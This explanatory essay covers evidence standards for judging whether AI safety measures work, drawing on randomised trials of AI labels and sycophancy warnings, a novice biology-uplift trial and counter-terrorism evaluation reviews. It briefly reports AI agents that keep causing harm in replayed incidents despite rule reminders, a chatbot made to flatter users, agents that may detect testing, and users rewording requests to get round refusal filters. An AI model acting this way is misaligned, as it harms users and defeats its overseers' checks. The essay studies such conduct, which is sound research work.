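# Evidence standards for judging whether AI safety measures work

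## What it takes to show that a safety measure works

An AI safety measure is anything that companies, governments or users do to reduce harm from artificial intelligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert assessment for governments, noted in a November update that the number of companies with written safety frameworks had more than doubled. It judged the overall effectiveness of current protections uncertain, partly because researchers lack shared ways to measure how well these protections work in real use. Researchers in medicine and public policy have faced the same difficulty for decades, and AI researchers now borrow their methods.

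Technical safety measures are called safeguards. Developers build some safeguards into a model, for instance by removing virology papers from its training data or by training it to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions. Other safeguards sit around the model. A misuse filter blocks a dangerous reply before the user sees it, and a sandbox keeps an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) away from the open internet. Watermarks and labels mark an image as AI-made. Organisational measures include red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, and outside evaluations, in which an independent group checks a new model for, say, hacking ability. In a safety framework, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) commits to stronger protections once a model reaches a stated level of capability. Laws can make such steps compulsory.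 For example, California's SB 53 sets disclosure rules for safety frameworks and incident reports.

### Four claims behind the word "works"

Saying that a safety measure works can mean that a company carried it out, that it changed a proxy, that it reduced the outcome, or that it was worth its cost. The outcome is the actual harm, such as a fraud or a poisoning. A proxy is an easier-to-measure substitute for the outcome, such as the share of test prompts that a model refuses. The *Magenta Book*, the UK government's guidance on evaluation, similarly distinguishes process evaluation (how did delivery go?), impact evaluation (what difference did the measure make?) and value-for-money evaluation (was it a good use of resources?). AI safety needs a separate category for proxies because evaluators can't always measure the outcome. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out,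 nobody stages a biological attack to evaluate a model, so evaluators measure proxies such as the time that volunteers need to plan one.

Labels on AI-generated content may work where they appear but have much less effect overall, because platforms often fail to apply them. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) checked how often Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube do so. Experts reviewed 500 posts by hand, and only 33% of the deepfakes they found carried a label from the platform. The team also uploaded AI-generated files with standard provenance signals, which are machine-readable marks of a file's origin, and the platforms labelled 61% of them. If a label halved the influence of every deepfake that carried it, but only a third of deepfakes carried one, total influence would fall by about a sixth, assuming labelled and unlabelled posts had similar audiences.

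Even if labels reached everyone they were meant for, they might not change anything. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, and 94.6% of those readers believed the label. The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the label made almost no difference to that. Readers who saw it ended up 0.11 points more supportive than readers who saw no label, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more. Even a 1.73-point reduction would be less than a fifth of the messages' average effect. A regulator who checked only whether labels inform people would still count this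 label as a success.

Proxy and outcome can also move in opposite directions. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students, in which some used GPT-4 for mathematics practice. With an ordinary chat interface, practice grades rose by 48%, but once the researchers took the tool away, these students scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. Another version of the tutor, with prompts designed to protect learning, raised practice grades by 127% and largely removed the later loss. Practice grades alone would have made both versions look beneficial, because the harm appeared only in the later test without the tool.

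The last consideration is whether the measure is worth its cost. A filter uses computing power and turns away some legitimate users, and the same money might prevent more harm elsewhere. Weighing these costs sensibly requires an estimate of how much harm the filter prevents. When reviewers looked at costly counter-terrorism programmes, they found almost no estimates of this kind.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

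The effect of a safety measure is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. Evaluators call the second outcome the counterfactual. A study has to estimate it, because nobody can observe the same service in the same month both with and without the measure.

Occasionally it is easy to estimate what would have happened without the measure. In an example from the UK government's guidance, a project brings water to a village and households then spend less time fetching it. Evaluators don't need a comparison village to attribute that change to the project. Similarly, if a company withdraws an image generator, the number of images the generator produces drops to zero because of the withdrawal. It is harder to tell whether fewer fake images circulate, since users can move to a rival tool.

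A randomised trial assigns people or systems by chance to have the measure or not. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, so the group without the measure shows what would have happened to the other group without it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test banners on a chatbot that flattered its users and took their side. Each of 2,610 participants discussed a real personal conflict with the chatbot over eight turns. They were randomly assigned to see no banner, a notice that the chatbot was AI, a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that warning plus a sentence on the damage this does. The two warnings lowered participants' moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations. None of the banners reliably weakened participants' belief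 that they were in the right or made them more willing to repair the conflict.

"No reliable effect" is a weaker claim than "no effect", as the same trial shows. Before it began, the team set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect of interest. Under the strongest warning, the confidence interval for willingness to repair the conflict had an upper limit of a 0.09 gain, which rules out a benefit of 0.15. The interval for belief in being right included improvements of up to 0.20, so a modest benefit remains possible.

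Researchers can run randomised experiments on software too. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) sets out a method for inserting checks at random into AI agents' runs and estimating how the checks change the final result.

Often, though, a developer turns on a safeguard for every user on the same day. Researchers can then use a quasi-experiment, which has no random assignment and instead uses a comparison group or an earlier trend to estimate what would have happened without the safeguard. One common design is difference-in-differences. Suppose that 4% of the replies on a chat service are harmful, and that the rate falls to 1% after the company adds a safeguard. Over the same months, the rate on a similar service without the safeguard falls from 4% to 2%, perhaps because a popular trick for getting around refusals has stopped working everywhere.

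| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service with the safeguard | 4% | 1% | −3 points |
| Similar service without it | 4% | 2% | −2 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | −1 point |

The safeguard reduced the rate of harmful replies by an estimated 1 percentage point in the difference-in-differences comparison, which means it prevented about 1,000 harmful replies in every 100,000. A before-and-after comparison gives a reduction of 3 points, but 2 of those would apparently have occurred without the safeguard.

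This estimate assumes that the two services' rates would have changed by the same amount without the safeguard. Evaluators can check whether the rates moved together in earlier months, which helps but doesn't prove that they would have kept doing so. The assumption fails, for example, if the company added its safeguard in response to an unusually bad month, because its rate would then probably have fallen more than the other service's even without the safeguard. It also fails if blocked users take their requests to the other service. If nobody had moved, the other service's rate might have fallen to 1.5%, and the true effect on the first service would be half a percentage point.

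"Alike" could mean the same fall in points or the same fall in proportion. Both give the same result in the example because both services start at 4%. If the comparison service had instead gone from 2% to 1%, an equal fall in points would put the counterfactual at 3% and the effect at 2 points, while an equal proportional fall would put them at 2% and 1 point. The estimate is also uncertain because the rates come from samples. With 1,000 randomly drawn replies per service and period, the 95% interval around the example's 1-point estimate runs from roughly 1 point of harm to 3 points of benefit. With 10,000, it runs from about 0.4 to 1.6 points of benefit.

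*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) applied the design to a real AI product, though not a safety measure. It compared petitions from the United States, Great Britain and Canada, before and after the platform introduced an AI writing tool, with petitions from Australia, where earlier trends had been similar. Across 279,131 petitions, the tool changed how people wrote but did not improve what their petitions achieved. The data covered only 11 weeks after the launch, so the study could have missed slower changes.

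### Three kinds of validity

Internal validity is how far a study's design rules out other explanations for its result. The before-and-after figure of 3 points has little of it, and random assignment usually provides a lot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several weaknesses particular to AI trials, including control-group members who secretly use a chatbot and providers that update the model during the study. Either can blur or distort the comparison even when assignment was random.

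External validity is how far a result holds outside the conditions of the study. Gallegos and colleagues tested messages that GPT-4o generated in June 2024. The messages contained evidence-based arguments about policies on which few people held firm views. The researchers expect that labels might matter more if AI messages became more personal and human-sounding. Their finding is good evidence about labels on that kind of text, but it gives little guidance on labels for a deepfake video of a politician.

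A test has construct validity if it measures the property its makers claim it measures. A model's refusal rate on a list of crude requests may reflect how well it recognises alarming words rather than how it handles a patient attacker. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed standardised safety tests and found that 68% relied on isolated, single-turn exchanges. It describes the tests' scores as a proxy of a proxy, because test designers first reduce "safety" to a set of prompts and then reduce the replies to a number.

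A study that is strong in one kind of validity can be weak in others. The chatbot trial by Ibrahim and colleagues has high internal validity, because only the banner differed between groups. But participants had a single conversation with a model that the researchers had instructed to take their side, which is quite different from months of ordinary use. The researchers also measured whether participants thought they should apologise, which is a proxy for whether they actually apologised.

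### Plausibility

Many measures come into use before anyone has run a study of this sort, so the case for them rests on a plausible mechanism by which they would reduce harm. Evaluators often write this mechanism out as a chain of steps, which they call a theory of change. For a deepfake label to work, the platform must detect the file and show the label, and the viewer must notice it, believe it and discount the content. Such a chain is evidence because it gives a reason to expect an effect, and it becomes stronger evidence as separate studies support each link. Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, also draw on this kind of reasoning.

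We cannot infer the size of an effect from its mechanism, and sometimes we cannot infer even its direction. Before their experiment, Gallegos and colleagues had good grounds to think that AI labels would make messages less persuasive, since earlier studies had found that people trust human authors more. They also had grounds to think that labels would make messages more persuasive, since a label might suggest technical expertise. The experiment did not clearly show either effect.

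*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) tested whether reminding an AI agent of a rule it is about to break prevents harm. It reran incident scenarios in which agents had repeatedly caused harm, changing one element at a time. When the user's message restated the rule, agents still caused harm in 67% to 80% of runs, depending on the model. The experiment also included a neutral note of equal length, because any extra text might change an agent's behaviour, and because scenarios chosen for their high harm rates may produce less harm on a second run by chance. With the neutral note, agents caused harm in 83% to 98% of runs. The two sets of scenarios were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but the reminder seems to have prevented only a little of the harm. Judging by the transcripts, the harm seems to have persisted because the agents did not recognise the hazard and the harmful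 step served the user's task.

Side effects are just as easy to miss, because they usually arise through a mechanism the designers did not have in mind. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews research finding that when only some posts carry a warning, people give more credence to the posts without one. Platforms label a third of deepfakes, so the labels could make the other two thirds more convincing. In an experiment described in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), the words "AI-generated" lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines whether or not they were true, so a label can reduce readers' trust in honest publishers.

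Theory-based evaluation is one way to test a mechanism without a control group. As the UK government's guidance describes it, evaluators gather evidence on each step between the measure and its intended outcome, and try to rule out rival explanations for the result. This suits measures that keep changing or that reach everyone at once, as many AI safeguards do. It can show that a safeguard contributed to a fall in harm or, if harm did not fall, which step failed, but it does not usually give a single figure for the size of the effect.

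## What happened when counter-terrorism measures were checked for results

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, governments spent heavily on preventing further attacks. In the United States, homeland security spending outside the defence department rose from $9 billion in 2000 to $32 billion in 2005. For *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) looked for evidence that such measures reduce terrorism. They followed the procedures of the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social programmes. In a systematic review, researchers try to find every relevant study and appraise them all under rules fixed in advance. Lum and colleagues found that hardly anyone had checked whether the measures worked.

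### From 20,000 reports to seven studies

Their search found 14,006 articles and 6,415 books on terrorism and political violence. Very little of this work analysed data. Of the peer-reviewed articles whose abstracts the team classified, 96% were thought pieces, in which the writers theorised or gave an opinion. Searches for words such as "evaluation" and "effectiveness" narrowed the results to 354 works that might assess a counter-terrorism measure.

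After a closer look, 80 works remained. Some had dropped out because the team couldn't find them. It found only 38 of the 64 books on its list and 79 of the 94 most promising articles and reports, so it may have missed a few evaluations. It also read only works in English and had no access to classified ones.

Lum and colleagues then dropped 59 of the 80 works because they did not test whether a measure had changed anything. Some described how a programme ran, or quoted people who called it effective. Others reported surveys of how prepared the public felt for another attack, or recommended an evaluation that nobody had carried out. Of the remaining 21 studies, 11 had designs too weak to separate a measure's effects from those of other causes.

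The last three studies the reviewers excluded were medical: a simulation of smallpox vaccination, an experiment testing a treatment for nerve-agent poisoning on monkeys, and a study of a blood test for anthrax antibodies. Their methods were good enough, but the reviewers lacked the expertise to interpret them. The reviewers had also searched for work on terrorism, which turned up only a small part of the medical research on these agents.

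That left seven studies. Two researchers, Enders and Sandler, co-wrote three of them, and five used versions of the same chronology of incidents. None used data after 2000, so the review contains no direct evidence on the measures that the extra billions paid for.

### How strong a study had to be

The reviewers used the Scientific Methods Scale, which ranks studies from 1 to 5 by internal validity, to decide which designs were strong enough. Sherman, Gottfredson and colleagues developed the scale when the US Congress ordered a review of crime-prevention programmes (*Preventing Crime*, 1998).

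| Level | Design | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Measure and outcome compared at a single point in time | Airports with detectors have fewer hijackings this year than airports without |
| 2 | Outcome before and after the measure, or a comparison group that may not be similar | Hijackings fall after an airport installs detectors |
| 3 | Comparable units with and without the measure | An airport with detectors and a similar airport without them |
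| 4 | Many units with and without the measure, allowing for other factors | Dozens of airports, adjusted for traffic and location |
| 5 | Random assignment of comparable units | A lottery decides which airports get detectors |

Higher levels rule out more rival explanations. In a level 1 study, the causation may be reversed, with airports installing detectors in response to hijackings. Something else may have changed over the same period, or a chance event, such as the arrest of a few very active offenders, may have lowered the count. The places that adopted the measure may also have already differed from the others. Random assignment generally deals with all of these problems.

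Lum and colleagues accepted studies at level 3 or above because a review limited to randomised trials would have had nothing to report. They also doubted that requiring randomised trials suits outcomes as rare as terrorist attacks. Sherman and colleagues had also rejected a stricter rule, writing that requiring two level 5 studies for each programme would "leave very little to say about crime prevention". They called a programme effective if at least two studies at level 3 or higher, with tests of statistical significance, showed that it worked and most of the other evidence agreed.

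Level 3 is still a meaningful requirement because it excludes simple before-and-after comparisons. But the scale doesn't measure external validity, so a study of airports in 1973 can score well and still be a poor guide to airports today.

### Eighty-six findings from seven studies

Six of the seven studies used interrupted time series analysis, and the other used a related form of regression. In an interrupted time series, researchers count events at regular intervals, such as every quarter, for years before and after a measure begins. They then fit a statistical model to estimate how much the count shifted when the measure began, projecting the earlier pattern forward to represent what would have happened without the measure. The model can account for an existing trend and for the tendency of each quarter to resemble the last.

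For example, suppose that attacks fall steadily from 20 a quarter to 13 over two years. A new measure then begins, and over the next two years attacks fall from 12 a quarter to 5. The average drops from 16.5 to 8.5, so a simple before-and-after comparison would estimate that the measure prevented eight attacks a quarter. An interrupted time series would estimate that it prevented none, because attacks were already falling at the same rate.

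The method can give misleading results when something else changes at the same time. In the review, a United Nations resolution against hijacking appeared to reduce hijackings, but it also supported metal detectors in airports. A resolution without metal detectors had no clear effect, so the detectors probably caused most of the reduction.

The seven studies yielded 86 findings because most of them estimated the effects of several measures on several kinds of attack, often in both the short and the long run. Lum and colleagues averaged the findings that came with a standard error, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The average was 0.30 more events per period after a measure began, with a 95% interval from 0.98 fewer to 1.59 more. Taken at face value, this gives no sign that counter-terrorism measures reduce terrorism on average.

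The reviewers offer the figure only as an illustration, and they are right to be cautious. A "period" is a month in one study, a year in another and a quarter in the other five, so 0.30 events per period is not a fixed rate. The events also range from threats to assassinations. The usual formulas for averaging assume that findings are independent, but many of these findings describe the same measure in overlapping data. For instance, if attackers switch from hijacking planes to taking hostages, the fall in hijackings and the rise in hostage-taking are connected.

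The average also leaves out many of the long-run estimates, because their authors did not report enough to calculate a standard error. A plain average of all 86 findings is quite different, at 2.81 more events. The findings also disagreed far more than chance would explain. The reviewers' measure of disagreement was 840, when it would be around 59 if every finding reflected one underlying effect.

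### Metal detectors, embassies, sentences and retaliation

The averages for particular measures are more informative, although they still mix different periods and types of attack.

| Measure | Events counted | Average change per period | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport metal detectors and screening | Hijackings | −6.3 | −8.8 to −3.1 |
| | Other attacks | +6.8 | +3.7 to +9.8 |
| | All of these | −1.0 | −2.9 to +1.0 |
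| Fortified embassies and protection of diplomats | All types studied | −0.5 | −2.2 to +1.3 |
| Military retaliation, short run | All types studied | +15.3 | +3.5 to +27.2 |

Airports began using metal detectors and tighter passenger screening in the early 1970s, and hijackings fell sharply. Over the same years, bombings, hostage-takings and other attacks rose by about as much. The reviewers suggest this may be displacement, where attackers blocked from one target or method turn to another. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, uses the review to rate the airport measures "Promising" against hijackings. According to the site, the combined effect on all attacks was not statistically significant, and the results may not apply to airport security today.

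The evidence that detectors reduced hijackings is stronger than the evidence that they increased other attacks. Hijackers had to pass through the airports that installed the detectors, so if the detectors worked, hijackings should have fallen suddenly. Bombings and hostage-takings elsewhere could have risen in the 1970s for many reasons. The increase still matters because it included attacks that killed or wounded people, and a study that counted only hijackings would have missed it.

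Making a target harder to attack does not always displace attacks to other targets. *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2018) examined the security measures that followed September 11. If protecting targets inside the United States had merely moved the threat, attacks on American targets abroad should have increased, but the results did not support this prediction. Criminologists call the opposite of displacement a diffusion of benefits, in which targets that a measure does not cover also become safer.

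For embassy protection, the average change in attacks was close to zero, and the results for different kinds of attack showed no clear pattern. The interval around that average includes about two fewer attacks per period, so the protection may have helped somewhat. The evidence on harsher sentences for hijackers comes from one study, Landes's analysis of American hijackings from 1961 to 1976. It showed no clear effect, but Lum and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove harsher sentences fail.

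Military retaliation had the most worrying results. Most of these findings concern the American air raid on Libya in 1986, which followed a bombing at a Berlin discotheque. Attacks increased in the short run, but the increase was mainly in threats, minor bombings and other incidents without casualties. The review found no clear long-term effect. Another study suggested that the raid deterred attacks on American targets in the long run, but the review excluded it because its design was too weak.

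### More studies, but still few answers

Research on counter-terrorism grew after 2006 but settled little. *Dealing with uncertainty* (van Um and Pisoiu, 2015) surveyed this later work and concluded that the field had an "illusion of knowledge". It found that researchers often disagreed about a measure because they had judged it by different standards. For example, one supporter of American drone strikes cited the estimated 3,300 militants killed, a study looked at whether terrorist attacks fell afterwards, and critics pointed to civilian deaths, recruitment by militant groups and damage to relations with Pakistan.

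Van Um and Pisoiu propose judging each stage of a policy separately. For example, a government trying to cut off terrorist funding can pass a law (delivery), the law can lead banks to freeze money (a proxy), and the loss of money can lead to fewer attacks (the outcome). Success at an early stage doesn't guarantee success later, since a group may find other funds, just as it may replace a leader who has been killed.

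They also stress that it is hard to attribute a change to any one policy. One study compared violence in Afghanistan before and after targeted killings, although other policies were also in force. This criticism applies more to the later literature than to the Campbell review, which excluded simple before-and-after comparisons. But the interrupted time series in the review have a milder version of the same problem, because governments often respond to a wave of attacks with several measures at once.

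More recently, the Campbell Collaboration has worked with the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States on a series of reviews about violent extremism. *Update on Campbell's Countering Violent Extremism programme* (Neyroud, Aziz and Kubicek, 2024) reports early fears that too many would be "empty reviews" like the one from 2006. Some were nearly empty on the question of effectiveness. The team that reviewed police programmes for building ties with communities found 2,273 potential studies and could accept only one.

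*Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence* (Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, 2024) reviewed programmes that give people at risk of extremism a tailored plan of support. It found 47 relevant studies, none of which met its standard for judging effectiveness. Evaluators struggle to agree on what to measure and to establish how many participants would have turned to violence without the programme. They also have trouble getting data, and withholding support from a control group raises ethical and security concerns.

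Lewis, Marsden and colleagues (2025) found 29 studies of programmes that work with children and teenagers outside the criminal justice system for their review, *Non-Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation*. Only one of the studies could inform a judgement on effectiveness. It followed at-risk young people in an East African city who attended group sessions. Those who also received support at home had less than a fifth of the odds of joining an extremist group, compared with those who attended only the sessions. But the 95% interval was very wide, from a 10% to a 96% reduction in the odds, and the reviewers saw a serious risk of bias.

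Most of the studies in these two reviews deal with how programmes are delivered, such as how well agencies cooperate and whether staff have the right training. These studies can help managers run a programme but not decide whether to have one. Lewis and colleagues add that the lack of evaluations doesn't show that the youth programmes fail, or that arrest and prosecution would work better.

The evidence for the tools that officials use to assess who might become violent has a similar gap. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (2025) covers 20 studies, and in all of them researchers scored people whose outcomes they already knew, instead of scoring people first and then waiting to see whether the scores predicted violence.

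There are now more rigorous studies than in 2006, though few of them measure terrorism itself. For *Criminal justice interventions for preventing radicalisation, violent extremism and terrorism*, Sydes, Hine and colleagues (2023) started with 63,763 records about the work of police, courts and prisons and ended up with 70 studies, including 16 randomised trials and 52 strong quasi-experiments. Only 14 of the 70 measured terrorist incidents, and just one looked at displacement or diffusion. Many of the others measured things like how well investigators detect guilt or how agencies share information.

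Academic work on government responses to terrorism still relies mainly on case studies. In *Government Responses to Asymmetric Threats*, Radziszewski and Kharmats (2024) examined 192 empirical works from 2010 to 2023. About 5% used time series models, and only one used a quasi-experimental method such as difference-in-differences.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI safety measures are hard to evaluate for several of the same reasons as counter-terrorism measures. Some of the harms that most concern governments, such as a biological attack planned with a chatbot's help, are very rare or have never happened, so researchers have few events to count. Other AI harms, such as fraud and fake sexual images, are common and could be frequent enough for an interrupted time series if someone recorded them consistently.

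People who misuse AI can also adapt. If one company's filter blocks a request, a user can reword it or try another company's model. An evaluator who looked only at the company with the filter could miss this displacement, just as one who counted only hijackings could miss a shift to other kinds of attack. To detect it, the evaluator needs data on other models too, or on the harm itself.

Secrecy makes evaluation harder in both fields. Lum and colleagues accepted that some information about terrorism needs protection, but thought governments often kept more secret than they had to. They pointed out that police forces once believed they could not give crime data to researchers, and that policing improved after many forces changed their minds. AI companies hold much of the data evaluators would need, and they have commercial, privacy and security reasons not to share it.

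Urgency makes evaluation harder in both counter-terrorism and AI safety. After a crisis, officials tend to introduce measures everywhere at once, which leaves no comparison group. They may also settle for checking plans instead of results. When a US House subcommittee held a hearing on counter-terrorism strategy in 2004, government auditors had to check whether national strategies stated a purpose, assessed risks, set goals and assigned responsibilities. A strategy could do all of this without preventing any attacks. Similarly, counting how many AI companies have written safety frameworks doesn't show whether those frameworks make AI safer.

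AI researchers can copy the system they are studying, whereas nobody can rerun 1973 without airport metal detectors. A developer can run identical copies of a model on the same thousand requests, with and without a safeguard, and repeat the test whenever the model or the safeguard changes. Because the copies are alike from the start, the comparison doesn't need random assignment to make the groups similar. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* used this approach to rerun incidents with one element changed at a time.

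However, these tests copy only the AI system, not the people who use it or the world around it. Counter-terrorism has always had some tests of this kind. The monkey experiment that Lum and colleagues set aside was well controlled and gave evidence that a drug protects against nerve agents, but it couldn't show how many lives the drug would save in a real attack. Similarly, engineers could pass a thousand hidden guns through a metal detector and measure very accurately how many it caught, but they still wouldn't know whether hijackers would switch to bombs.

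This limitation matters most when the harm comes from human misuse, because copying a model doesn't show what a determined person will do after the model refuses to help. It matters less when an AI agent causes the harm itself, such as by deleting a company's files while carrying out a task. Researchers can then run the agent hundreds of times and watch what it does, although the results may not carry over if the test differs from real use or the agent can tell that it is being tested. Terrorism researchers cannot copy an attacker and compare what he does with and without a metal detector in his way.

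## The case for controlled trials of safety measures

Controlled trials compare similar people or systems with and without a safety measure. They are needed because sensible measures have often disappointed. Labels on AI-written messages, warnings on a flattering chatbot and the American air raid on Libya all had a plausible rationale, but none clearly had its intended effect. These cases suggest that a good rationale is weak evidence of an effect, though they don't prove that most safety measures fail, because nobody has tested most of them.

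Without a comparison group, a company can compare harm before and after it adds a safeguard, but it may mistake the effects of other changes for the safeguard's. It can also ask experts how well the safeguard will work, but two trials from 2025, one in a biology laboratory and one among programmers, suggest that experts are poor at predicting how AI affects people's performance.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

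In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. It was unclear whether a novice could turn such answers into successful laboratory work. Active Site, another nonprofit, ran a randomised trial that summer to find out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the results.

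Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before the assignment.

Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three core tasks together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The team used a harmless virus and kept the tasks biologically separate. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group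 had produced them.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists the share of each group that succeeded at each task.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring the RNA in a sample | 10% | 7% |
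| **All three core tasks** | **5%** | **7%** |

Before the trial, the team chose success at all three core tasks as the main outcome. Four of the 77 participants with AI succeeded at all three, compared with five of the 76 without. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The result is more informative in percentage points, where a rough calculation from the same counts gives a range from a 10-point fall to a 7-point gain.

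The trial also had less statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) than planned. The team had expected about 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because so few succeeded in either group, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned comparison. They also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with AI had a higher completion rate on 21. AI models from mid-2025 probably gave novices modest help with individual tasks, and a very large effect is unlikely.

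A METR researcher who helped run the trial warns that it may understate the help available to a real attacker. 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image to it, though pictures might have helped them work out what had gone wrong. Other developers may also need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. The trial tested only novices, and testing whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons would be much harder, partly because success in novel research is difficult to define. Models have also improved considerably since 2025, so the trial doesn't show how much current models help. The researcher advises AI companies to develop safeguards before a trial reveals an urgent need for them, since good filters take months to build.

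### Experts expected a larger effect

Before the results came in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the share of each group that would complete all three core tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares these predictions with the outcome. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

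| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed with AI. Their median forecasts imply a gain of 15 percentage points, well outside the range consistent with the trial's results. However, they also imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 2.3, which the trial could not quite rule out. Much of the error came from underestimating how hard the work is for a beginner. The virologists underestimated this the most, although their medians imply the smallest proportional benefit from AI. With only 17 virologists, the differences between groups of forecasters could easily be due to chance.

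Learning the result led 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey to lower their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. Nine raised their estimate and 30 kept it the same. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. For a hypothetical repeat in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the forecasters' median estimate of the risk was 0.7%.

For METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues had 16 developers complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and outside experts in economics and machine learning expected a cut of nearly 40%. Tasks instead took 19% longer with AI. Even afterwards, the developers believed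 AI had saved them about 20% of their time.

METR began a follow-up later in 2025 with newer tools. The raw results pointed towards a speed-up, but METR did not trust the size of the estimate. Some developers had refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and others had held back tasks for which they especially wanted it, so the tasks left in the study were probably those on which AI helped least. The earlier slowdown was a finding about particular tools in early 2025, and the follow-up suggests that it did not last.

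Hong and colleagues cite separate evidence that forecasters tend to overestimate effects in social science. None of this work includes expert predictions of what a safety measure would do. If experts overestimate safety measures too, companies will rely on safeguards that barely work, which is worse than the excessive caution that results from overestimating how much AI helps attackers.

### What makes a trial credible

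Random assignment does not guarantee a good trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines based on five principles. Three are construct, internal and external validity. Another, statistical conclusion validity, concerns whether the data support the claimed effect, including its size. The last is transparency, which means that other researchers should be able to see what the team did, repeat the analysis and check the result.

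Several of the guidelines limit a team's freedom to pick a flattering result. Researchers should preregister, or publicly record the main outcome and planned analysis before they collect data, and then report any changes to the plan. Active Site preregistered its trial but later changed the statistical test and lowered the threshold for success in producing a virus. It made both changes before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI, so it could not have chosen them to favour one group.

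Under the guidelines, researchers should also work out in advance how many participants they need, and require strong evidence before claiming a new effect. The threshold for the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect, is 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, keep the usual threshold and ask for at least 95% power, because they think overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm.

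The stricter threshold suits trials of whether a safeguard stops attackers, because the dangerous mistake in those trials is to see an effect that isn't there. It is less suited to trials of whether AI helps attackers, where the danger is missing a real effect. The stricter threshold also raises the number of participants needed by about 60% if power stays at 90%.

When a trial finds no significant difference, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. The study of chatbot warnings took a similar approach.

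Dropouts can undo the benefits of random assignment, so under the guidelines the main analysis should count everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. In the Active Site trial, 25 people left early or missed too many sessions. With everyone included, the p-value for the cell-growing task was 0.059. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it (p = 0.025). The lower p-value is not necessarily stronger evidence, because people who persist with AI's help may differ from those who persist without it.

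Another guideline asks researchers to track who actually used AI. Four of the 76 people in Active Site's internet-only group admitted using it occasionally, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that it is becoming harder to keep control groups free of AI as search engines build it in.

The guidelines also warn about changes to the model during a trial. Active Site deliberately gave participants new models as companies released them, including GPT-5 on day 28. This kept the trial realistic, but the result doesn't describe any single model.

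The guidelines are based on long experience in medicine, psychology and economics, but nobody has yet tested whether following them leads to better studies of AI.

### Measuring a risk is different from measuring a safeguard

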